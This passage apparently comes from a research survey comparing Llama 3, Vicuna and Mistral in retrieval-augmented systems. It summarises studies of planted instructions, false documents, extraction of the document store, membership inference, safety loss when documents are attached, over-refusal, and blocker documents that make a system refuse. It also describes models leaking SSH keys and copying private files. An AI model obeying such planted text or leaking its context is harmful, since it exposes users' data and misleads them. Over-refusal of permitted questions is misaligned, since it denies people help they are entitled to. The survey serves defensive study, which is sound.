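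The retriever did not return this document in any of the collections. Chaudhari and colleagues got a similar result when they tried to save effort by repeating the trigger word several times before the command. Their document did not reach the top five for any of the three triggers they tried.

Chang and colleagues then added a short prefix before the instruction. They chose the prefix's tokens for one question by sending trial texts to the embedding model and reading the resulting vectors, without seeing the model's parameters. The table shows how often the retriever then returned the document in its top five results.

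| Collection | 3-token prefix | 5-token prefix | 10-token prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-MARCO | 8% | 35% | 74% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 49% | 99% |
| HotpotQA | 11% | 80% | 100% |
| Average of all 11 | 28% | 63% | 94% |

A prefix cost about 21 cents to produce with a commercial embedding service. The attack's success depended on how closely the genuine documents matched the question, while the size of the collection made no visible difference. On MS-MARCO, the fifth-best genuine passage had an average similarity of 0.82 to the question when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. Having several good pages on each topic would therefore give the library some protection against planted instructions, much as repeated true answers protect it against false ones.

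The attacker in this study must predict the user's question and have access to the system's embedding model, because prefixes made for one model often fail on another. A Phantom document needs only the trigger word to appear in the question, but its string is far longer (128 tokens by default) and was tuned with access to the retriever's parameters.

Chang and colleagues then tested the complete system with 12 generators, excluding questions the system already answered "Yes" before the attack. They rounded the published rates to the nearest tenth, so the averages below are approximate.

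| Generator | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Average of all 11 collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Instruct | 60% | 50% | 30% | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 50% | 30% | 50% | 56% |
| Vicuna 13B | 80% | 70% | 60% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 40% | 10% | 40% | 51% |

As in *Phantom*, Llama 3 8B Instruct obeyed more often than Vicuna 7B, here by 18 percentage points. Vicuna 13B obeyed about as often as Llama on average, but much more often on the three question-answering collections in the table. Six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, each obeyed between 69% and 83% of the time on average, and the smallest obeyed most often.

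The base version of Llama 3 8B, which has had no training in following instructions, obeyed hidden instructions less often than the Instruct version. The gap was wider for a 3-billion-parameter Llama, whose base version obeyed 35% of the time, compared with 53% for the Instruct version. This suggests that the training that makes a model useful as an assistant also makes it more likely to obey instructions hidden in documents. Base models rarely serve as assistants, so an operator could not benefit from the difference.

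The attack success rate averaged about 65% across the 12 generators Chang and colleagues tested, although they describe the rates as often close to 1 and conclude that nearly any model can be reliably hijacked once the planted text enters the top results. On HotpotQA, the retriever returned the planted document for every question in the retrieval test, yet Vicuna 7B answered "Yes" about 10% of the time, Llama 3 8B Instruct 50% and Vicuna 13B 70%. Unless retrieval worked much worse in the complete system, the choice of generator made a large difference there.

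The consequences again grow with what the operator lets the model do. In one system, several model-driven programs worked together on a user's email, and the user asked only for a summary of emails on a common subject. In up to 80% of trials, a single planted message led GPT-4o to run code that copied out the user's SSH keys, the credentials for logging in to other computers. GPT-4o is a closed model, so the danger isn't limited to models with open weights.

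### Why another test found only 40%

De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino (2024), in *Rag 'n Roll*, found a much lower success rate against complete RAG systems. Most of their attacks settled at around 40%, or up to 60% if answers that give both the false and the true version count as successes. Their default generator was Llama 3 8B, with six retrieved passages per question.

The researchers used 119 questions from Natural Questions, which GPT-4 had reworded to make the model less likely to recite an answer from training. The collection held one genuine document for each question and 3,000 unrelated ones. Before any attack, the system answered 75% of the questions correctly. They then added a document containing a wrong answer and sorted the replies into four groups.

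| Planted document | True answer only | False answer only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| A false document, unaltered | 43% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| The same, with the question placed just before the false claim | 39% | 39% | 19% | 3% |

More elaborate ways of raising the document's rank worked no better than copying the question into it, and some worked no better than leaving it unchanged. Two unaltered false documents worked about as well as a single improved one. Changing the passage length or the randomness of the model's output hardly mattered. Replacing Llama 3 with Llama 2, GPT-3, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Sonnet also had only a marginal effect.

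*Rag 'n Roll* mentions prompt manipulation in its subtitle, but its documents contain false answers rather than instructions to the model. This explains much of the gap between its 40% and the 69% that Chang and colleagues measured for Llama 3. In *Rag 'n Roll*, the genuine document was usually in the prompt too and competed with the false one. Chang's planted text told the model to disregard everything else, and Llama 3 often did. The two experiments also used different questions and collections, so the 29-point gap can't be attributed to the instructions alone.

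The two groups also disagree about which stage matters. De Stefano and colleagues call the language model the last line of defence, while Chang and colleagues consider retrieval the weak point. Each group is probably right about the kind of text it studied. In *Rag 'n Roll*, about two of the six retrieved passages came from the planted document even when nobody had tuned it, because a false article about a topic matches questions about that topic. The attack then mostly failed at the generator. An instruction doesn't naturally match users' questions, so it never reaches the generator without a tuned prefix.

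### Reciting the documents

A hospital that keeps its protocols and patient letters in a document store may worry more about the store leaking than about wrong answers. A planted document can cause a leak, as it did with Mistral on ChatRTX, and so can a user who asks the model for the store's contents.

Chaudhari and colleagues hid a command in a retrieved document and tested it on Llama 3, Vicuna and Gemma. The command told the model to repeat all the text in its context, and they measured how far the reply differed from the retrieved passages and how long the longest exact copy was. The Vicuna models were much more likely to comply than Llama 3 or Gemma, and they copied large parts of the passages unaltered. In contrast, Llama 3 carried out the plain command to give a biased opinion about twice as often as Vicuna.

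Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, tested the other route, in which the user makes the request. They used 1,165 Wikipedia articles written after 1 November 2023, too recent for the models to have learned in training. The user sent one of 230 old trivia questions, to make the retriever fetch passages, followed by an instruction to copy out the text that came before it. That text included the passages, because most RAG software places them before the user's question. The table gives the ROUGE-L score, which measures how much of the passages reappears in the reply in the same order. A perfect copy scores 100.

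| Generator | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 91 |
| Llama 2 13B | 84 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 81 |
| Llama 2 7B | 80 |
| Mistral 7B | 79 |
| Vicuna 13B | 70 |

The Llama 3 figure comes from a later experiment in the same study, which repeated the original procedure. Vicuna copied the least of the six models and Llama 3 the most, the opposite of the order in *Phantom*. The obvious difference is that the request to copy came from the user here and from a document in *Phantom*. Llama 3 may give more weight to users' requests to copy, but that fits poorly with how readily it declared its hatred of Xbox when a document told it to. The two studies also used different passages, measures and sizes of Vicuna. The safest reading is that an operator can't infer how a model will respond to instructions in documents from how it responds to users' requests, or the reverse.

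Copying depended far more on instruction training than on model family. For Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Mixtral, the instruction-tuned versions scored on average 66 points higher than the base versions. Larger models also copied more faithfully, and Qwen1.5 with 72 billion parameters scored 99. Qi and colleagues varied the retrieval settings with Mistral 7B and found that it leaked more text when the system retrieved longer passages and when the software split documents at the ends of sentences. An operator might choose either setting to improve the answers.

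Qi and colleagues added a line to Llama 3's system prompt telling it not to repeat any content from the context, but this only lowered the score for copied text from 91.3 to 91.1. Changing how the model processes the positions of texts in its input, to separate the system prompt from the user's query and the passages, lowered the score to 71. Combining the two lowered it to 67, so the model still copied a lot of text.

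Closed systems also leaked. Qi and colleagues tried 25 custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own files, in fields such as law, finance and medicine. The simple request no longer worked, but a more technical one got text from the files of all 25 within two attempts. With 100 questions they recovered 41% of a 77,000-word novel from one of them. From a GPT they had loaded with the recent Wikipedia articles, a much larger collection, they recovered 3%.

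### Checking whether a document is in the store

In membership inference, the attacker already has a document and wants to know whether the system has it too. The answer can itself be sensitive, for instance if the document is a patient's letter and the store belongs to an addiction clinic. A publisher could use the same method to find out whether a company had loaded its books without permission.

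*Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (Anderson, Amit and Goldsteen, 2024) uses the most direct test of whether a document is in the store. The user pastes in the text and asks whether it appears in the context, yes or no. The paper tests Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on two collections, patients' questions to online doctors and Enron emails, each with 8,000 documents in the store and 2,000 kept out. Because the user pastes in the whole text, the retriever found over 95% of the stored documents, so the differences in results come almost entirely from the language models.

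They then tried a defence in which the prompt template told the model that questions about what its context contains were forbidden and that it should answer "unanswerable". The table gives the percentage of texts for which each model answered yes.

| Generator and collection | Stored texts | Texts not stored | Stored texts, with defence | Texts not stored, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, patients' questions | 95 | 20 | 9 | 0 |
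| Mistral, patients' questions | 42 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Llama 3, Enron emails | 78 | 30 | 42 | 4 |
| Mistral, Enron emails | 61 | 17 | 52 | 6 |

If an attacker had equal numbers of stored and unstored texts and the system had no defence, trusting the model's answers would give the right result for 88% of the patients' questions on Llama 3 and 66% on Mistral. For the Enron emails the figures are nearly equal, at 74% and 72%. Mistral leaked less on the medical data mainly because it often failed to recognise text that was in its retrieved passages, not because it was cautious about answering. Every operator wants a model that reads its passages accurately, but such a model leaks more here.

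The defence helped Llama 3 more than Mistral, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Anderson and colleagues put the prohibition in Llama's system prompt, which Meta trained the model to follow. For Mistral, they put it in the ordinary text because they believed Mistral had no system prompt. When they also moved the retrieved documents into Llama's system prompt, the share of stored texts that got a yes answer fell to 0% and 1%.

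But with that arrangement, an attacker who could also see the probabilities that the model assigned to its words identified 49% of the stored Enron emails with no false alarms, up from 28% with no defence. Anderson and colleagues did not test how the arrangement affects planted instructions. It could plausibly make the model more likely to follow them, because it places documents in the section that the model has learned to obey most.

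Llama 3's near-perfect result also depends on the attacker asking a crude question. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a method that asks the system a series of questions and never includes a copy of the document. On a system that rewrites users' queries before searching, with Llama 3.1 8B as the generator, this method correctly judged whether a document was stored 91% of the time, against 73% for the direct question. With Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, the figures were 95% and 53%. With false alarms limited to 1% of unstored documents, the method still identified 51% of the stored ones on Llama 3.1 and 90% on Phi-4. A rule against questions about the context would probably not help much, since the attacker never asks about the context.

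## What does refusal training do once documents are attached?

Of the three families, Llama 3 had by far the most refusal training. But developers mostly train refusals on questions without documents, whereas a RAG system adds several pages of text. With that text in the input, a model may answer harmful questions it would otherwise decline. It may also decline harmless questions because of something in the documents, and an attacker can cause this deliberately.

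### Harmful questions, with Wikipedia attached

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models. The questions came from nine existing test sets and covered 16 kinds of risk, from malware to unlicensed legal advice. Each model answered them once without documents and once with five paragraphs retrieved by keyword search from 20 million in English Wikipedia. Nobody had planted anything in the corpus, so only the user had harmful intent. The prompt told the model to use only the five paragraphs, although letting it add its own knowledge hardly changed the results. Meta's Llama Guard 2 then judged each answer safe or unsafe.

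Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without documents and 9.2% of the time with them. Its unsafe answers fell into 7 of the 16 risk categories without documents and all 16 with them. Eight of the eleven models tested became markedly less safe when documents were attached.

Wikipedia has detailed articles on many dangerous subjects, so An and colleagues checked whether the retrieved paragraphs themselves contained harmful answers. Two models screened each set of five paragraphs, and the researchers reviewed the flagged sets by hand. Only 5.3% of the sets had at least one paragraph containing a harmful answer to the question. The table gives the percentage of answers that were unsafe in each case.

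| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | Documents with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 8.7 | 19.9 | 60.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Zephyr 7B (a descendant of Mistral) | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |

Llama 3 8B gave 81.8% of its unsafe answers when all the retrieved documents were harmless, partly because 94.7% of document sets were harmless. An unsafe answer was four times as likely when the set contained a harmful paragraph, but removing every harmful paragraph from the corpus would only have lowered Llama's unsafe answer rate from 9.2% to about 7.9%.

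Mistral's rate was already higher than Llama's without documents. Over all documents, version 0.2 rose from 8.7% to about 22%, and version 0.3 from 20.5% to about 37%. Llama's rate grew thirtyfold while Mistral's roughly doubled, but Mistral's increases of 13 and 17 percentage points were larger than Llama's 9. Zephyr's overall rate was about 39% with or without documents, presumably because its developers had removed the safety training and it already refused few requests. An and colleagues did not test Vicuna.

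Two patterns appeared in a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave when the attached documents were harmless. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, such as turning an article on climate change denial and how to counter it into a misleading speech promoting denial. In other cases, it added harmful material it had learned in training, although the prompt told it to use only the documents. It would not have revealed that material without the documents.

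An and colleagues suspect that both patterns have the same cause. Safety training teaches a model to decline certain questions, but summarising supplied text is a different task, and relevant documents may make the topic seem acceptable. Once the model starts to answer, it draws on all its knowledge to give a helpful response. They did not examine the models' internal workings to test this hypothesis, but it fits their finding that a single document was enough to change a model's behaviour and that more documents generally made it worse.

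A further test makes Llama's use of its own knowledge more surprising. The researchers gave the models harmless questions with five irrelevant paragraphs, so a correct answer could only come from what the model had learned in training. The two Mistral versions answered about 12% of the questions correctly, while Llama 3 8B answered 0.3%. So when the documents were irrelevant, Llama followed the instruction to use only the documents, but it seems to have followed it less strictly when they were relevant.

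The judge, Llama Guard 2, is a weak point in this experiment. It agreed with another safety classifier on 85% of answers, so some of its labels are probably wrong. It is also more likely to flag several paragraphs on a dangerous subject by mistake than a one-sentence refusal. Some of the risk categories depend on the setting. A law firm that loads statutes into its document store wants answers to legal questions, but the test would count those answers as unlicensed legal advice.

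An and colleagues also tuned prompts to make Llama 3 8B answer harmful questions when no documents were attached. Most of these prompts failed once documents were added. Attaching documents therefore helps a user who simply asks a harmful question, but may hinder one who relies on a tuned prompt.

### Documents with the answer and documents without it

A live search engine chose the documents in that experiment, so their relevance varied from question to question. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) used documents chosen in advance. It tested five open-weight models on 346 harmful questions, each based on specific information in a Wikipedia article. Every model answered each question under four conditions: with no documents, with the article that contained the answer, with articles on the same topic that didn't contain the answer, and with random harmless articles.

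Claude Opus 4.7 compared each reply with a reference answer and decided whether it conveyed the harmful information. Two human annotators each agreed with at least 95% of its labels on a sample of 100. Higher "accuracy" on harmful questions in the table therefore means that the model gave harmful information more often. The last row comes from a separate set of harmless questions, for which the model also received the answer. Ministral 3 8B is a later small model from Mistral AI, not a version of Mistral 7B.

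| Questions and documents | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no documents | 6.4% | 26.0% |
| Harmful, article with the answer | 41.3% | 90.7% |
| Harmful, articles on the topic only | 4.3% | 18.8% |
| Harmful, random articles | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Harmless, documents with the answer | 87.8% | 84.4% |

The last row matters because a model can look safe by being bad at reading documents. In experiments by An and colleagues, for example, Google's Gemma 7B refused 22% of harmless questions even though the answer was in the prompt. Llama 3.1 did not have this problem and read harmless documents slightly better than Ministral, so its lower score on harmful questions must come mainly from declining to answer them. Its refusal training still blocked many answers, but it failed about two times in five when the answer was in the prompt. Ministral scored as well on harmful questions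 as on harmless ones, so there is little sign that it declined any.

Both studies found that a document containing the answer greatly increases the risk, and that Llama remains more cautious than the Mistral models. Both also show that testing a model alone does not reliably predict its behaviour in a RAG system. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B was the third safest of the five models in *RAG-Safety-Bench* without documents, but the least safe when the documents contained the answer.

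Studies disagree about whether relevant documents that don't contain the answer make models less safe. In the experiment by An and colleagues, such documents raised Llama 3 8B's unsafe answers from 0.3% to 7.9%. In the table above, Llama 3.1 and Ministral both scored lower with such documents than without any. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also had three classifiers judge the replies, and counted a reply as harmful if at least two judged it harmful. On that measure, Llama, Ministral and Gemma 3 gave harmful replies about as often as they did without documents, or less often, and only Qwen was clearly worse.

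The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the two studies asked different kinds of questions. Each question in *RAG-Safety-Bench* requires particular information, such as a named method, that an article on a related topic doesn't supply. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also left out requests to write harmful content or give specialised advice, both of which An and colleagues included. Almost any article on a topic can help a model write a misleading speech about it, and legal and financial advice were among Llama 3 8B's weakest categories even without documents. The two groups also used different Llama versions and judges, so only testing both question sets on one system could show whether the questions explain the disagreement.

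Qwen's replies support the idea that attaching documents can lead a model to give harmful information from its own knowledge. Without documents, Qwen refused to answer a dangerous question. With documents on the topic, it said that they did not contain the information, then answered anyway. With random documents, it said that the information was missing and did not answer. Llama and Ministral did not show this effect on average.

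The models gave the fewest harmful answers with random documents, but often only because the documents lacked the relevant information. Asked about a violent act, Microsoft's Phi-4 declined on ethical grounds when it had no documents, but when it had random articles it explained that they were about gardening. Indira Saravanan and Fraser argue that researchers should count these replies separately, because a model that declines only for lack of information may answer when given a relevant document.

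The results with random articles are also evidence against a stronger claim in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), that the mere presence of retrieved text weakens a model's safety. The paper compared models on their own with versions that could search Wikipedia or the web. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that two models refused in each of two sets.

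| Model | Set 1, no search | Set 1, Wikipedia search | Set 2, no search | Set 2, Wikipedia search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98 | 86 | 82 | 65 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 95 | 81 | 86 | 57 |

Most of Llama's drop in refusals occurred with one retrieved document, and repeated searches that returned ten documents each added little. But Yu and colleagues did not test irrelevant documents. The version with search also included instructions to search and answer, which they acknowledge may have overridden the model's safety training. Their experiment therefore shows that adding a search function lowers refusals, but not whether the retrieved text or the instructions are responsible.

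Their refusal rates may also be unreliable. A copy of the same Llama model, modified to remove its refusals, still refused 79% of the first set and 58% of the second. Either the modification worked poorly or the measure counts replies that are not refusals.

### Harmless questions and alarming documents

The opposite error appears when a harmless question retrieves harmful documents. For example, a nurse might ask a hospital's assistant how to assess chest pain, and the search might also return a page about forged medical certificates.

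In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) combined harmless questions with three, five or seven passages, some harmless and some harmful, in fifteen arrangements. Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the questions, while Qwen1.5 7B refused 4.7%. Llama seldom refused when all the passages were harmless, but its refusals rose steeply with the number of harmful ones. It refused most often on chemical subjects, followed by medical and legal ones, all fields in which an organisation might well want an assistant to search its own documents.

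Heavy refusal training is a plausible cause of Llama's caution, but some of these refusals may have come from the prompt, which told the model to answer only from the passages. When every passage was harmful, none answered the harmless question, so a model that followed the prompt should have declined. Maskey and colleagues did not separate refusals on safety grounds from refusals for lack of information. The percentages come from only 263 harmless questions spread over all the arrangements, and nobody ran the same test on Mistral or Vicuna.

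### One document that silences the assistant

An attacker can exploit this tendency by planting a text that makes the system refuse to answer. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) calls such a text a blocker document. A restaurant owner might use one to keep bad reviews out of an assistant's summaries. A refusal attracts less suspicion than a false answer, because users have seen many refusals and have no claim to check.

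The attacker adds a single document and knows the exact question, but not which retriever or generator the system uses. Like a PoisonedRAG text, the document starts with the question, but it continues with a short string that reads as gibberish. The attacker finds this string by automated trial and error, editing the document and checking how the system's reply changes. The attack aims for one of three kinds of reply: that the documents lack the information, that answering would be unsafe, or that the answer would be misleading.

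The system returned five passages per question. The blocker document was among them more than 97% of the time for the question it targeted, and never for other questions. The remaining passages were genuine. A question counted as jammed if the system answered it before the attack, correctly or not, and failed to answer it afterwards. GPT-4 Turbo classified replies as answers or non-answers, and its labels matched a human reader's more than 90% of the time.

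Shafran and colleagues used 100 questions each from Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, with two different retrievers. The table averages their results over both retrievers and the three kinds of reply. The last column gives the share of questions across both datasets that the system left unanswered before any attack.

| Generator | Jammed, Natural Questions | Jammed, MS-MARCO | Unanswered before the attack |
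|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 67% | 63% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 49% | 40% |
| Llama 2 13B | 55% | 54% | 21% |
| Vicuna 7B | 47% | 45% | 17% |
| Vicuna 13B | 42% | 38% | 17% |
| Mistral 7B | 37% | 35% | 20% |

All three Llama models were easier to jam than Vicuna and Mistral on both datasets, although the gap between Llama 3.1 and Vicuna 7B on MS-MARCO was only four points. Even Mistral, the most resistant model, lost more than a third of its answers to one document.

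Llama 3.1's jamming rate also understates the share of questions it would leave unanswered, because the rate excludes questions it already failed to answer before the attack. Those made up 30% to 51% of questions, depending on the dataset and retriever. If they are counted, Llama 3.1 would have failed to answer about four in five Natural Questions queries after the attack, compared with about half for Mistral.

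In this form, the attack took roughly 5,000 test queries to stop the system from answering one question, because the search needed about 160 rounds on average, with 33 trial replies in each. An operator who limited or monitored each person's queries would probably notice. Few of the finished documents worked on models other than the one the attacker had tuned them for.

Repeated correct answers in the corpus protect against jamming, as they do against false documents. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, three versions of the jamming attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini on 59–87% of queries with the original Natural Questions corpus, but on 5% or less with the enlarged corpora.

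### Is the safest model the easiest to silence?

Shafran and colleagues compared their results with published safety rankings. Llama 2 7B was the easiest model to jam, although DecodingTrust, a benchmark covering toxicity, privacy and robustness, ranked it as the most trustworthy of the 7-billion-parameter models in the comparison. SALAD-Bench and ALERT also ranked it first among the models they shared with the experiment, in SALAD-Bench's case together with its 13-billion-parameter version. Vicuna and Mistral had weaker safety scores in most of these rankings but were harder to jam.

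Their explanation is that safety benchmarks partly measure how reluctant a model is to say something unsafe. A model that declines whenever an answer might be harmful scores well, but an attacker can make it refuse an ordinary question just by making the answer look doubtful. The same caution would then protect against harmful requests but make the model more vulnerable to blocker documents.

With DecodingTrust, however, Shafran and colleagues could compare only three models. Two of them, Vicuna and Mistral, were about equally resistant, so the correlation depends on Llama 2 7B alone. Mistral's DecodingTrust score is also for a version fine-tuned by another group. A fourth benchmark, SafetyBench, placed Llama 2 7B below other models in some of its tests. Shafran and colleagues describe the jamming results as uncorrelated with SALAD-Bench and ALERT, although they write elsewhere that higher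 safety scores are associated with greater vulnerability.

Six models provide only weak evidence about the effect of refusal training. If the training had no effect and the models came out in random order, the three Llama models would still take the first three places one time in 20. Even that figure overstates the evidence, because the two sizes of Llama 2 had the same safety training and the two Vicunas are also closely related. If each pair is counted as one model, four remain, and by this rough calculation the two Llama entries would take the first two places by chance one time in six.

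Other results in the same study test the explanation better, and some support it. Without any tuned string, a document containing little more than the question jammed Llama 2 7B on about 20% of questions and Mistral on 7–10%, but never Vicuna 7B. Fluent passages that GPT-4 wrote to discourage an answer jammed Llama 3.1 on 27–53% of Natural Questions queries, compared with 8–28% for the two Vicunas and 14–29% for Mistral. The Llama models seem to stop answering more easily.

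In a test of at most 50 questions, a jamming attack succeeded against Vicuna 7B on 72% of questions and Llama 2 7B on 60% when the system retrieved three passages. With five passages, the rates were 39% and 66%. A model's resistance can therefore change with the number of passages retrieved, which has nothing to do with its safety training.

Vicuna's advantage also disappeared when the blocker document simply told the model to refuse. The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions queries that these documents jammed, with Contriever as the retriever.

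| Generator | Ordered to say that information is lacking | Ordered to say that answering is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 87 | 80 |
| Llama 2 13B | 87 | 61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73 | 47 |
| Vicuna 7B | 77 | 82 |
| Vicuna 13B | 86 | 50 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 21 |

When instructed to refuse on safety grounds, Vicuna 7B did so more often than any Llama model, despite having almost no refusal training. Mistral mostly ignored that instruction but readily obeyed one to say it lacked information. An attacker who can put a plain instruction in the documents doesn't need the model to have refusal training, only to follow instructions. Writing such an instruction takes no trial and error, so the lower jamming rates of Vicuna and Mistral are not a reason for an operator to consider them protected.

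The results for different types of refusal also don't fit well with the idea that the attack worked mainly by triggering safety training. Documents aimed at a safety refusal jammed 67% of questions on average for Llama 2 7B and 60% for Llama 3.1, only slightly more than the 61% and 58% for documents aimed at "not enough information". The search stopped as soon as the reply contained "I don't know", whichever refusal it was targeting. Many of the jammed replies were probably ordinary admissions of ignorance, which the system prompt had told the model to give when the passages were insufficient.

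Llama 3.1's strict obedience to that prompt may matter more than its refusal training. The model left twice as many questions unanswered as the other models before the attack, and its predecessor almost never answered from its own knowledge when An and colleagues gave it irrelevant paragraphs. A blocker document that makes the evidence look insufficient would be well suited to attacking such a model. Obedience to the prompt can't explain the result for Llama 2 7B, which answered as many questions as Mistral before the attack but was nearly twice as easy to jam.

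*Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) tested the link to refusal training more directly and on far more questions. The attack document contains a harmful request and an instruction to respond to it instead of the user's question, so that the model's safety training triggers a refusal. The researchers inserted one document for each of 4,232 questions from HotpotQA, 2,995 from Natural Questions and 6,070 from MS-MARCO. They did not test Llama 3 or Mistral. The table gives the percentage of questions the system refused to answer after the attack.

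| Generator | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 97 | 69 | 58 |
| Llama 2 13B | 91 | 63 | 65 |
| Vicuna 7B | 95 | 48 | 45 |
| Vicuna 13B | 93 | 41 | 43 |
| Vicuna 33B | 65 | 32 | 26 |

On Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, Llama 2 refused 14 to 22 percentage points more often than Vicuna models of the same size. With thousands of questions, gaps that large can't be noise, and they are what one would expect if refusal training made the difference. On HotpotQA, though, the two families refused at almost the same rate, possibly because the questions were already difficult for the system. It had failed to answer 43% of them before the attack, compared with 13% on the other two datasets. Many of the questions it did answer may have been so borderline that any disturbance would stop it from answering.

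Vicuna's high rates show that a model can refuse without deliberate refusal training. Vicuna presumably learned to refuse from ChatGPT. Llama 2's extra training probably explains why its rates were higher than Vicuna's on two datasets, but Vicuna's learned refusals were enough for the same document to stop it from answering more than 40% of questions at the two smaller sizes.

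## Does the family name predict how a model will behave?

Researchers comparing Llama 3, Vicuna and Mistral did not all test the same releases. Jiang and colleagues put their 175 unsafe requests to the original Mistral 7B Instruct of 2023. Shafran and colleagues used version 0.2 in their jamming experiments, Zhurekbay and colleagues used version 0.3 to test false documents, and An and colleagues tested both. LMSYS built Vicuna 1.3 on Meta's original LLaMA and Vicuna 1.5 on Llama 2. "Llama 3" can mean version 3, 3.1, 3.2 or 3.3.

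| Experiment | Llama 3 family | Mistral family | Vicuna family |
|---|---|---|---|
| False documents (Zhurekbay and colleagues) | 3.1 8B | 7B v0.3 | None |
| Hidden instructions (*Phantom*) | 3 8B | 7B, compressed, in ChatRTX | 7B v1.5 |
| Harmful questions (An and colleagues) | 3 8B and 70B | 7B v0.2 and v0.3 | None |
| Harmful questions (Indira Saravanan and Fraser) | 3.1 8B | Ministral 3 8B | None |
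| Jamming (Shafran and colleagues) | 3.1 8B | 7B v0.2 | 7B and 13B v1.3 |

Comparing results across these rows mixes differences between families with differences between releases, and releases can differ a lot.

### Differences within a family

In the harmful-question tests by An and colleagues, Mistral 7B v0.2 was closer to Llama 3 8B than to its successor, v0.3, in how often it gave unsafe answers. Without documents, its rate was 8 percentage points higher than Llama's and 12 points lower than v0.3's. With harmless documents attached, the gaps were 12 and 15 points. A routine upgrade from v0.2 to v0.3 would therefore have given an operator a less cautious model. Mistral AI has published so little about its safety training that outsiders can only guess what changed.

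However, An and colleagues tested two sizes each of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and all four were safer than every Mistral in the study, whether the models were given no documents, harmless ones or harmful ones. An operator can infer from the family name that a Mistral will probably answer more harmful questions than a Llama, but not how many more.

Size had no consistent effect within the Llama line. When the documents contained a harmful answer, Llama 2 gave unsafe replies 26.1% of the time with 7 billion parameters and 11.2% with 70 billion. But the larger Llama 3 did slightly worse than the smaller one.

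Model size changed jamming rates by 5 to 12 points, too little to alter the order of Vicuna and Llama 2. But blocker documents transferred poorly between models in the same family. In tests by Shafran and colleagues, documents tuned against Vicuna 7B jammed only 6–12% of questions on Vicuna 13B, and documents tuned against Vicuna 13B jammed 2–5% on Vicuna 7B. The same two sets of documents jammed 13–19% of questions on Llama 3.1 8B, which shares no weights with Vicuna. Models in the same family share a tendency to stop answering, but an attacker still has to tune the gibberish string for each one.

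Two models from the same family can handle hidden instructions almost as differently as two models from different families. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the two sizes of Vicuna differed nearly as much as Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B Instruct did.

Which of two models in the same family is more vulnerable can also change from one test to the next. Jaiswal and colleagues typed adversarial prompts directly into small models, with no documents involved. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters followed 31% of 94 injection prompts, and the 3-billion version followed none. On 73 longer jailbreak prompts, which use role play and invented scenarios to get past refusals, the smaller model complied with 7 of the 42 it finished processing, and the larger one with 36 of 52. Mistral 7B also scored 0% on the injection prompts, but it often returned an empty reply, which would also be a failure in a working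 system.

### What explains the harmful answers?

A model might give fewer harmful answers because of its refusal training, its size, its poor use of documents, or its closer adherence to them. An and colleagues measured enough about each model to separate these explanations. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, along with their results on 445 harmless questions when the documents contained the answer and when the documents were random. All figures are percentages.

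| Model | Correct, answer in documents | Correct, random documents | Unsafe, no documents | Unsafe, harmless documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 65.8 | 8.6 | 0.3 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 7.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 65.4 | 12.3 | 8.7 | 19.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 66.3 | 12.5 | 20.5 | 35.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 63.6 | 11.9 | 38.5 | 36.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 42.5 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 2.2 |

The two Mistrals and Zephyr are the same size, read documents equally well and fall back on their own knowledge equally often, but their rate of unsafe answers without documents ranges from 8.7% to 38.5%. Differences in training are therefore the likely cause. Zephyr, the Mistral descendant that had lost its safety training, fits this explanation. Reliance on the documents doesn't seem to explain safety in the two Llamas either. Llama 2 used its own knowledge far more often than Llama 3 when the documents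 were irrelevant, yet they gave unsafe answers at the same rate.

Gemma 7B is the exception. Its rate is low largely because it read the documents poorly and often wrongly concluded that they held nothing relevant. The Gemma name does not reliably predict how later models behave. In tests by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, Gemma 3 12B answered 90% of harmless questions correctly from the documents, and it gave the harmful information 75% of the time when an article contained it.

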